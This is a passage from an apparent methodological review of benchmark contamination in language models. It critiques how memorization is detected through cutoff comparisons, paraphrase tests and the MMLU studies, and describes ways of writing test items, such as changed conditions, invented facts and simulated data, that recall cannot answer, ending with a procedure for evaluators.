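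The researchers chose 40 papers known to be in the training data of OLMo2-7B-Instruct and wrote one cloze question and one generated question about each. They then ranked 10,000 training documents by influence. For the cloze questions, the source paper ranked first 77.5% of the time and was always in the top three. For the generated questions, it ranked first 17.5% of the time and in the top three 25% of the time.

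This suggests that the transformation weakened the link to the source without removing it. A random document would rank first about once in 10,000 tries, but the source paper did so for seven of the 40 generated questions. The high rates for cloze questions are weaker evidence of memorization than they look. These questions contain most of the paper's abstract, so shared wording could raise the influence score even if the model didn't remember the missing words.

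Questions about news events also suggest that the comparison can miss recall. Zhang and colleagues made multiple-choice questions from Wikipedia's archive of current events, then had o4-mini reword them without changing the options. Rewording shrank the accuracy gap after the cutoff from −7.59 to −4.99 points for GPT-4o-mini and from −2.65 to −0.62 for GPT-3.5-turbo. For GPT-4, the gap changed from −1.04 to +2.81.

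A model can't work out the result of an election held after its cutoff by reasoning, although the answer options may help it guess. Memory should therefore help with the older questions however they are worded, so GPT-4's better score on the newer ones doesn't mean it stopped using memory. The older questions may have been harder, or the difference in scores may be noise. So a score that doesn't fall after the cutoff is poor evidence that a model isn't recalling answers.

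### Original and reworded questions

Comparing scores on each question and a reworded copy avoids changes in difficulty over time, but it assumes that the new wording prevents recall and leaves the question exactly as hard. *SPENCE* (2026), which tests models that turn plain-language questions into database queries, builds these assumptions into its hypotheses. If accuracy stays the same after rewording, it infers either robust generalization or no contamination. If accuracy falls as the wording moves further from the original, it attributes the drop to memorization or leakage. Neither hypothesis covers a model that has never seen the questions but is sensitive to wording, or one that recognizes a question despite the changes.

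Models are often sensitive to how a question is worded. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models several wordings of each question from four benchmarks. On GSM8K, every model's average accuracy across the wordings was 3.3 to 6.4 points lower than on the original questions. These drops could look like evidence that GSM8K had leaked to all 13 models.

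However, taking each model's most common result across the different wordings removed most of the drop. GPT-4.1 scored 94.0% on the original questions, 89.7% on average across wordings, and 93.6% by majority. If it had been recalling answers that it couldn't work out, it should have failed most of the reworded versions of those questions, and the majority score would have fallen too, so scattered mistakes are a better explanation. Some of the rewordings may also have changed the question, since human annotators judged only 92% to 98% of a sample to be exactly equivalent to the originals.

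Rewording can also change how hard a whole benchmark is. HellaSwag asks a model to choose the most plausible ending for a passage. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* reports that clean models scored about 21 points lower on a reworded version of HellaSwag, a drop as large as that of deliberately contaminated models. Alterations can make questions easier too. In *Contamination Detection for VLMs using Multi-Modal Semantic Perturbation* (2025), a clean model that answers questions about images scored 44.2% on the originals and 52.0% on the altered versions.

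One solution is to measure the same gap in a model that hasn't seen the questions and subtract it. If that model loses 21 points on the reworded questions and the tested model loses 30, only the 9-point difference suggests recall. Testers need to know that the comparison model hasn't seen the questions, because if both models have, the subtraction removes part of the effect they are looking for.

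Many testers use another language model to reword questions, and *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025) warns that the scores then reflect both the model that wrote the new wording and the model that answered it. Strict checks on the rewordings reduce errors but can leave an unrepresentative set of questions. In *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026), only 138 of 200 questions had a paraphrase that passed every check, and the researchers dropped the other 62 from the paraphrase tests.

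Rewording also fails to prevent recall when the training data contained reworded versions. Models trained on paraphrases of a benchmark scored 9.1 points lower on the original questions than on the paraphrases, after subtracting the clean model's gap, and comparing the two scores flagged none of these models. The same study detected the leak by comparing the paraphrases with newly written equivalent questions, on which the models did much worse. Semantic duplicates are common in training data for at least some benchmarks, so testers can't assume that a model has seen only the original wording.

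### Three experiments on MMLU

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* combines a search for leaked questions with two tests of how models respond to altered ones. It covers six models and MMLU, a benchmark with questions in 57 subjects. According to its abstract, science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) was the most contaminated category in all three experiments, but the results of the second experiment don't support this.

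In the first experiment, the researchers searched the web for 513 questions, nine from each subject. They counted a question as contaminated if the top five search snippets contained the exact text of the correct answer and more than 30% of the question's eight-word sequences. They flagged 13.8% of the questions.

GPT-4o rewrote 100 questions from six subjects in two ways. One version paraphrased the question, and the other also replaced key names with descriptions. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the originals to 56.4% on the paraphrases and 54.5% on the versions with descriptions.

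The third used the same 513 questions. The researchers hid one wrong option, told the model which option was correct, and asked it to fill in the missing one. In a separate task, they hid a long word in the question. They counted a question as memorized if the model reproduced at least half of the hidden option or the exact hidden word. On average, the models met this standard for 72.5% of the questions.

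| Category | Flagged by web search | Accuracy drop when descriptions replaced names | Hidden option at least half reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | 18.1% | 9.0 points (computer science, mathematics, biology) | 55.9% |
| Professional | 12.7% | 19.8 points (law) | 44.8% |
| Social sciences | 12.1% | – | 39.1% |
| Humanities | 10.3% | 11.0 points (history, ethics) | 38.0% |

STEM ranks first in the web search and the hidden-option test, but last among the three categories in the rewriting test. The study argues that the large drop in ethics matches the web search, which flagged 66.7% of philosophy questions. But that is six of nine questions, and the humanities as a whole had the lowest rate. The rewriting test is also too small to rank subjects reliably. With about 17 questions per subject, one question changes a model's score in that subject by 6 points.

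The study's averages also conflict. It reports an average drop of 7.0 points across the six models but 11.5 points across the six subjects, although both figures should summarize the same answers.

Finding a question online doesn't show that a model recalled it. Short numerical answers can also appear in search results by chance, which may have raised the share of STEM questions flagged. The study estimates that leaks added 5.4 points to STEM scores, but it didn't measure the effect. It multiplied the reported accuracy by the share of flagged questions and then by 0.4 (0.74 × 0.181 × 0.4 = 0.054).

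It attributes this method to *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024), but that paper subtracts a model's score on the clean questions from its score on the whole benchmark. Such a comparison does not always find a gain. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta found extensive overlap between MATH and its training data but no increase in the score, although it noted that its criterion for overlap may have been too loose.

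Replacing a name with a description adds a step, because the model must first work out what the description refers to, and this extra difficulty may explain the drop in accuracy. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and scored 8.9 points higher on them than on the originals, while four of the other five models scored lower. Its own phrasing may be easier for it to process.

The hidden-text test has a poor baseline. The study estimates the chance of guessing a hidden word by treating every word in the vocabulary as equally likely, but the rest of the sentence often makes one word obvious. Hidden answer options can also be predictable. If a question about two statements offers "True, True", "False, False" and "True, False", anyone can supply the fourth option. Such patterns may be especially common in STEM. Running the same test on newly written questions would have shown how often models succeed without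 having memorized the text.

The results for DeepSeek-R1 look like a technical error. It reproduced at least half of the hidden option for 76.6% of the questions, the highest rate of any model, yet never reproduced an option or a hidden word exactly. The other five models produced the exact word at least half the time. The study proposes that DeepSeek-R1 memorized the questions' meaning but not their wording. A simpler explanation is that the scoring program compared the hidden text with a long response that included the model's reasoning, which would share many words with the hidden option but never match it exactly. DeepSeek-R1 also scored only 29.2% on the original questions in the second experiment, close to the 25% expected from guessing, which also suggests a problem with reading its answers.

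The researchers could have made a stronger case by checking whether the questions they found online were also the ones on which rewording lowered accuracy. Because they deliberately used different questions in the first two experiments, they could compare results only by subject and broad category.

### The argument from newer models

Some researchers defend a benchmark by pointing out that newer models don't score steadily higher on it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that if memorization were the main cause of high scores on *RPC-Bench*, each newer model should do better than the last. The benchmark tests how well models understand computer science papers, using questions based on exchanges between the papers' authors and reviewers. On a combined measure of correctness and completeness, Claude 4.5 improved on Claude 4, from 58.5% to 64.6%, but GPT-5.2 scored 65.4%, down from 68.2%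 for GPT-5.

This argument assumes that newer models had more exposure to the test papers. All the test papers date from 2024, and Zhang and colleagues list January 2025 as the training cutoff for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so models of that generation could already have trained on all of them. A later cutoff would then add little exposure. The argument also assumes that more exposure leads to more recall, which isn't guaranteed, because models forget training text and developers change what they include.

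The argument also requires everything else that affects the score to stay the same or improve. Suppose an older model recalls 20% of the answers and solves half of the rest by reasoning, for a score of 60%. A newer model that recalls 40% but solves only 30% of the rest scores 58%, which is lower even though it recalls twice as much. Changes in style can also lower a score. Claude 4.5's answers were almost twice as long as Claude 4's, and its score for conciseness fell from 41% to 31%.

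A steady rise wouldn't show that memorization was responsible either, because newer models are usually better at reasoning. Both patterns can occur with a lot of recall or very little, so the order of the scores provides almost no evidence about how much the models recalled.

Chen and colleagues have a better defense because they give each model the paper along with the question, as in *BenchBench-Protocol*. This limits the benefit of memory. They could check how much memory contributes by asking the same questions without the papers.

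## Writing test items that recall cannot answer

Because recall is hard to detect after a test, some test writers try to create items whose answers a model can't have memorized. They usually start from a published problem and change its wording, its numbers, a condition that determines the solution, its scientific field, its data, or who can see it. Each change blocks only some kinds of leakage and can also make the item harder or easier for reasons unrelated to memory.

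### Rewriting the DNA question

In the original question, a technician washes a silica column with water instead of ethanol and finds no DNA in the final tube. A test writer could change it in these ways:

1. **Wording.** A student rinses her column with water before collecting her sample, which turns out to contain no DNA. What went wrong?
2. **Numbers.** A column holds 10 micrograms of DNA, and each rinse with water releases 80% of what is left on it. The technician discards the first rinse and keeps the second. How much DNA does she collect? (The first rinse removes 8 micrograms and the second removes 80% of the remaining 2, so she collects 1.6.) Another version could use 12 micrograms and 75%, which gives 2.25.
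3. **A condition.** This column holds DNA in water and releases it in ethanol. The technician washes it with water, passes more water through and finds no DNA in that liquid. (The DNA is still on the column, and the last step needed ethanol.)
4. **Scientific field.** A dye sticks to a resin in salty water and comes off in acetone. A chemist washes the resin with acetone, discards the liquid, passes more acetone through and finds that it has no color. (The dye left with the wash.)
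5. **Data.** The item lists how much DNA was in each liquid the technician collected. In one version, 92% is in the wash. In another, 95% ran straight through when the technician loaded the column. (The first points to the wash and the second to a failure to bind.)
6. **Access.** The question stays the same, but the test writer never publishes it.
7. **Invented facts.** The column contains dorvane, a made-up material that holds DNA below 30°C and releases it above 40°C in any liquid. The technician loads the column at 20°C, washes it with ethanol at 50°C, passes water through at 50°C and finds no DNA. (The warm wash released it.)

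In the dorvane version, remembering that the wash should contain ethanol doesn't help, because the technician did use ethanol. The writer can add a second version in which every liquid is at 20°C, so the DNA never leaves the column. A model that always blames the wash will get one of the two versions wrong.

Dorvane's unfamiliar properties are what keep a model from answering from memory, and the item must state them in full. If dorvane behaved like silica, a model could treat it as silica and give the remembered answer despite the invented name.

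| Change | Leakage it blocks | Leakage it leaves | New confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Exact copies | Semantic duplicates, source documents, methods | Sensitivity to phrasing, accidental changes in meaning |
| Numbers | Memorized final answers | Worked methods | Harder or easier arithmetic |
| A condition | Memorized answers and solution steps | Published methods for the new condition | A harder problem |
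| Scientific field | Copies and sources from the original field | Sources in the new field, general methods | Unequal knowledge of the two fields |
| Data | Stored answers | Methods of analysis | Ambiguous data, programming errors |
| Access | Copies of the item itself | Source documents, semantic duplicates, methods | Small samples, errors that outsiders can't check |
| Invented facts | Answers and source documents | General strategies | Conflict with what the model knows about the real world |

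General strategies, such as tracing where a product left the column, survive every change, which is acceptable in most tests.

### When the remembered method stops working

Rewording a test item offers the least protection against recall. *Reveree* (2026) tested AI agents on challenges that require taking a program apart to find a hidden string, called a flag. On picoCTF, one of its two sets of challenges, renaming the challenges and paraphrasing their descriptions changed solve rates by at most 5 points. But models could recall picoCTF flags from the descriptions alone, so the paraphrasing had apparently left much of that recall intact.

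*MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compares two kinds of change to 279 of the hardest problems in the MATH benchmark. Twelve PhD students together wrote two new versions of each problem. The original method still worked on one version, which usually had new numbers. In the other, a small change made that method fail. Both versions had new answers.

In one original problem, ten people sit at a round table, three are picked at random, and the task is to find the probability that they were sitting together. There are 120 possible groups of three and 10 of them are consecutive, so the answer is 1/12. A version with twelve people would use the same method. In the harder version, the three people give presentations in a set order, and the task is to find the probability that the first sat next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must sit between the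 other two, which is true of 20 of the 720 possible ordered selections, so the answer is 1/36.

| Model | Original | Same method works | Original method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

After modest changes that left the original solution method valid, MetaMath-13B's score on problems from MATH's official training set fell from 32.3% to 7.3%, while its score on problems from the test set rose from 5.2% to 7.8%. The model had probably memorized answers to many of the training problems and could work out few of them.

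o1-mini had no such drop, so it wasn't relying on memorized final answers. Its 16-point drop on the harder version is more difficult to interpret. The rewritten problems require more advanced mathematics, as Huang and colleagues intended, and a model with no memory of the originals would also find them harder. To look for recall, the researchers read 20 of o1-mini's errors and attributed about 40% of them to memorization, such as applying the original method without checking that it still worked.

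A wrong answer can suggest recall if it fits the original version of the problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed the round-table problem in 10 of 20 attempts, and in about three of those it reduced the new condition to the old one and answered 1/12. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) reports the same kind of error in a test of eleven models on 149 altered versions of 25 well-known logic puzzles. Models confidently repeated solutions that no longer fit.

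A test writer can use this by choosing a change that turns the remembered answer into a particular wrong one, then counting how often that answer appears. On the question about the column that releases DNA in ethanol, that wrong answer is "use ethanol for the wash". A careless reader who had never seen the original could also make this mistake, so the count needs a baseline, such as the rate of the same mistake among people who don't know the protocol.

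### Familiar equations in unfamiliar forms

*LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to the discovery of scientific equations. A system receives measurements and a description of each variable, and has to find the equation that connects them. An older benchmark used 100 equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures, but a model may be able to name these equations from the variables alone.

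For the first part of the new benchmark, the researchers swapped the quantity to predict with one of the inputs. One of the original equations gives the energy of an oscillator:

*E* = ¼*m*(*ω*² + *ω*₀²)*x*².

To predict the frequency *ω* instead, multiply by 4 and divide by *mx*², which gives *ω*² + *ω*₀² = 4*E*/(*mx*²). Then subtract *ω*₀² and take the square root:

*ω* = √(4*E*/(*mx*²) − *ω*₀²).

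With *m* = 2, *ω* = 3, *ω*₀ = 1 and *x* = 2, the first equation gives *E* = 20, and the second gives back *ω* = 3. Both equations describe the same physics, but few textbooks print the second.

The 100 equations produced 471 candidates. A computer algebra program could not solve 53 of them, and the researchers removed another 307 for being much longer than typical Feynman equations, which left 111.

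The second part has 128 problems that combine established terms with invented ones. For example, the rate equation for a chemical reaction might add an artificial term, *kA*²/(1 + *βA*⁴), to the usual decay term −*kA*, where *A* is a concentration. GPT-4o proposed the terms and judged whether they were new, and two experts checked that the results were plausible.

The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini. For the first column, the model had no data. For the others, it worked inside LLM-SR, a search system that repeatedly proposes equations, fits their constants to the data and builds on the best equations.

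| Problems | Right equation, no data | Right equation, LLM-SR | Predictions within 10%, LLM-SR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearranged equations | 7.2% | 31.5% | 39.6% |
| Invented terms, chemistry | 0% | 11.1% | 52.8% |
| Invented terms, biology | 0% | 16.7% | 29.2% |
| Invented terms, physics | 4.5% | 9.9% | 36.4% |
| Invented terms, materials science | 0% | 20.2% | 88.3% |

LLM-SR with GPT-4o-mini found 31.5% of the rearranged equations, the best result of any system. It found about 13% of the invented-term equations, weighted by the number of problems in each field. The paper's best score of 28.1% for the invented-term problems is from another system and covers only the materials problems.

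Systems did worse on the rearranged equations than on Feynman originals of the same length, which Shojaee and colleagues take as a sign that memory helped with the originals. But length is only a rough measure of difficulty, and a square root of a difference may be harder to find than a product. Shojaee and colleagues tested only systems that use language models. A conventional search program with no knowledge of physics would have been a good control, because a similar drop in its score would suggest that the rearranged equations are harder to find.

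Rearranging an equation also fails to rule out recall. A model that has memorized the energy formula can solve it for *ω* with a few lines of algebra and needs the data only to check the result. For this reason, *Learning to Design SR Solvers* (2026) uses only the invented-term problems. Its best system found 12.7% of those equations.

Results in *L2G-SR* (2026) fit this concern. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, direct prompting matched LLM-SR on the rearranged equations, at 34.2% each, but did worse in all four fields with invented terms. In materials science, direct prompting scored 24% and LLM-SR scored 60%. However, in the original no-data test, the same model came within 10% on under 2% of the rearranged equations, so the two kinds of direct prompting must have differed considerably. A newer system, *AutoSR* (2026), recovered all six of the rearranged equations reported in its paper,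 in 6 to 16 minutes each, but these were selected problems.

Invented terms block recall of the whole equation but add a different problem. On the materials questions, LLM-SR usually predicted the data very accurately without finding the intended equation. If two equations fit the measurements equally well, reasoning can't show which one the test writer chose, so a low score may mean that the data didn't determine the answer. Grading adds further uncertainty, because a language model decides whether two equations match. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) had to correct its judge, GPT-5, which tended to alter the constants in the right answer.

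### The same solution in another science

*ISOSCI* (Abdaljalil, Serpedin and Kurban, 2026) presents a benchmark of 144 pairs of problems from physics, chemistry, biology and earth science. The two problems in each pair are meant to require the same reasoning steps but different facts.

In one pair, the physics problem is to find the pressure of 2.0 moles of an ideal gas that fills 49.2 liters at 300 kelvin. The solver recalls *P* = *nRT*/*V* and gets 1.0 atmosphere. The chemistry problem is to find the pH of a weak acid with concentration *C* = 0.10 and dissociation constant *K* = 1.8 × 10⁻⁵. The solver recalls pH = −log √(*KC*) and gets 2.87. In both, the solver must recall a formula, insert the numbers and calculate. Neither problem is knowledge-lean, because neither includes the formula.

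The researchers used the pairs to study the benefit of long chains of thought. In two of their five comparisons, they switched a model's reasoning mode on and off. In the other three, they compared a reasoning model with a standard one. A gain is a question that only the reasoning version answered correctly.

| Comparison | Pairs with a gain on one problem | Pairs with gains on both | Questions gained / lost |
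|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini and GPT-4o-mini | 16 | 0 | 16 / 87 |
| Qwen3-32B, on and off | 17 | 2 | 21 / 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, on and off | 8 | 0 | 8 / 9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3 | 8 | 0 | – |
| QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-72B | 14 | 4 | – |
| Total | 63 | 6 | – |

In 63 of 69 cases (91%), gains from reasoning modes appeared on only one problem in the pair. Abdaljalil and colleagues argue that better reasoning would have helped with both, since the steps are the same. They conclude that reasoning modes mostly help models retrieve facts.

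The paper doesn't calculate how often gains would be one-sided by chance, but its figures allow an estimate. Five comparisons of 144 pairs make 720 chances for a gain, or 1,440 counting each question separately. The models gained on 63 + 2 × 6 = 75 questions, a rate *p* of 5.2%. If every question had that chance of a gain, independently of its partner, the expected results would be:

- gains on both problems: 720*p*², or about 2 pairs
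- a gain on one problem: 720 × 2*p*(1 − *p*), or about 71 pairs

About 97% of the gains would then be one-sided. Using a separate rate for each comparison gives almost the same result. Gains were rare, so they would seldom have coincided whatever caused them. The observed 91% therefore doesn't show that the gains came from knowledge.

The six two-sided gains exceed the two expected by chance, which may mean that the problems within a pair share something. But the chance estimate assumes that all questions are equally likely to show a gain, and a question that the standard model already answers correctly can't show one. If the standard model tends to fail both problems in the hardest pairs, two-sided gains will be more common even without shared reasoning.

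The reasoning mode may also have brought little improvement to explain. With it on, Qwen3-32B gained 21 correct answers and lost 20, and Gemini gained 8 and lost 9. Small random changes in the answers could produce this pattern. Also, 88 of Qwen3-32B's 288 responses were unusable with reasoning on and 86 with it off, mostly on harder questions.

Some pairs are faulty as well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the partner problems and was one of the three models on the panel that approved 217 of 429 candidates. One pair printed in the paper asks for the probability that a sample average falls between two limits. The listed answer to both problems is 0.6247, but the correct answer to the second is about 0.88, so a model that solved the second problem correctly would get no credit. Both problems also depend on the same statistical theorem, although paired problems are supposed to require different knowledge.

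Printing the necessary formula in both problems would better test the researchers' explanation. If reasoning modes mainly help with retrieval, most of their gains should then disappear.

### Simulated data with a known cause

*GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) contains 129 problems in genetics and related fields whose answers depend on simulated data. Li and Ho, from OpenAI, began each problem with a realistic type of analysis and avoided well-known textbook examples and papers. They then wrote a program to simulate the data, so they knew every cause and every source of error in it. The model gets the files, a short prompt and standard software, but no internet access.

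One problem concerns a made-up disease gene called DRX1. A child is at risk only if both parents carry a faulty copy, and then with a probability of one in four. One parent has tested negative, but the test misses some carriers. If *r* is that parent's remaining chance of being a carrier and *f* is the share of carriers among potential partners, the risk is

*r* × *f* × ¼.

A model may have memorized this formula, but it can get *r* and *f* only from the data. It has to work out how often the test misses carriers, exclude DNA that only looks like a faulty gene, and estimate *f* for all the listed partners, not only the tested ones. No paper contains the correct values, which are 0.0396 for *r*, 0.00277 for the final risk, and about 0.28 for *f*, as implied by the other two.

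Simulation also helps ensure that each problem has one defensible answer. Li and Ho run plausible but wrong analyses to confirm that their results differ clearly from the correct one. They grade answers against the estimate that a correct analysis of the files would produce, which may differ slightly from the value set in the simulation. For example, if a simulated fair coin lands heads 53 times in 100, the right estimate is 0.53.

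In June 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7% of the GeneBench-Pro problems at its highest reasoning setting and 3.7% with reasoning turned off. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 16.0%. Stored answers can't explain these scores, but remembered methods probably contributed. Li and Ho require each problem to be solvable with standard or well-supported methods, and a reviewer quoted in OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) listed subject knowledge among the requirements for solving them. The benchmark measures whether a model can choose and adapt known methods, so a failure may come from missing knowledge or poor reasoning.

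Knowing the standard procedure was not enough to solve one problem in the results, in which a model had to estimate the amount of a protein from six fragments, two of which gave misleading readings. GPT-5.5 corrected for differences between batches and then averaged all six fragments. GPT-5.6 Sol left out two fragments because their readings disagreed with the rest.

New problems can also contain mistakes. Outside experts reviewed 84 candidates, and two had such serious flaws that Li and Ho withdrew them. In another, the official solution implemented a standard genetic method incorrectly, so a correct analysis could have been marked wrong. The experts did not review the other 47 problems in the final set. Simulated data also has only some of the irregularities and gaps in documentation found in real studies, so a model that scores well on it may not do as well on real data.

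### Private, new and expiring items

Private test items can still have public sources, as some private protocols do, and good new items are expensive to write. An expert would need 10 to 40 hours to solve a typical GeneBench-Pro problem, at a cost of up to several thousand dollars, and writing and checking the problem probably takes at least as long. *ISOSCI* estimates that building its whole benchmark with language models cost $80 to $120, but this method led to errors that a human checker could have caught.

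High costs keep tests small. If a model solves about 30% of the problems with one attempt at each, its score has a standard error of √(0.3 × 0.7/*n*), where *n* is the number of problems. The error is 4 percentage points with 129 problems, 6 with 50 and 14 with 10. Li and Ho published 10 of their problems, gave 50 to the testing company Artificial Analysis and kept 69. Most models did worse on the 50 than on the full set, so scores on different parts aren't directly comparable.

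Private items also become less private with use, because testing a commercial model normally means sending the questions to the company that runs it.

Reusing test items can inflate scores even if no item enters the training data. Suppose a developer tests 20 equally capable versions of a model on the same 50 private items and releases the one with the highest score. If chance affects each version's score independently, with a standard error of 6.5 points, the released version's score will be about 12 points above its true level on average. Testing that version on new items would remove this bias.

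Expiring items limit both problems. An evaluator uses them for a short time, then publishes them and writes new ones. First Proof does much the same with its batches, and FrontierMath Erdős proposes to drop conjectures once they are solved. But each new set may be easier or harder than the last. Keeping a few items in every round can make the scores comparable, though those items are the most likely to leak.

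### A procedure for evaluators

An evaluator who wants to test reasoning with little help from recall could proceed as follows:

1. Write down the claim the score should support. A test of whether a model can explain known methods doesn't need to exclude recall.
2. Solve each item step by step and mark the decisive step. List every fact the solution requires, and put any that aren't common knowledge in the item.
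3. Search for published versions of the decisive step as well as the question. Record the source of the item and its date.
4. Write a familiar version, a version with a changed condition and a version with invented facts. Where possible, make the remembered answer wrong in a recognizable way.
5. Have experts solve the items without seeing the answers. Check that plausible wrong methods give different answers.
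6. Give all the versions to people who don't know the source, or to a program that can't, to find out whether the new versions are harder. A steady score across the training cutoff can't replace this check.
7. Prepare a copy of each item with a necessary fact removed. A model that still gives the intended answer has recalled or guessed it.
8. Choose the number of items in advance. With scores near 50% and separate items in each version, the difference between two versions has a standard error of 5 points if each has 200 items. Using matched items usually makes the comparison more precise.
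9. Keep some items unused until the final test, and replace them afterward.

For the DNA question, the copy for step 7 would describe dorvane without giving the temperature at which it releases DNA. A model that still blamed the warm wash would be guessing, perhaps because heat releases DNA from some real materials. If many models guessed correctly, the test writer could make dorvane release DNA when cooled instead.

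The evaluator should report the following beside the score:

- the score on each version, with its margin of error
- how often the model gave the remembered answer where it was wrong
- the score on items with a necessary fact removed
- the scores of people or programs used to check difficulty
- the model's training cutoff and the dates of the items and their sources
- the tools the model could use, and the number of refusals and unusable responses
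- how many items the evaluator discarded and why
- who had seen the items, and how many model versions had already taken the test

In a dangerous-capability test, the evaluator should keep the familiar items and report their score separately, because a recalled answer can still help someone cause harm.
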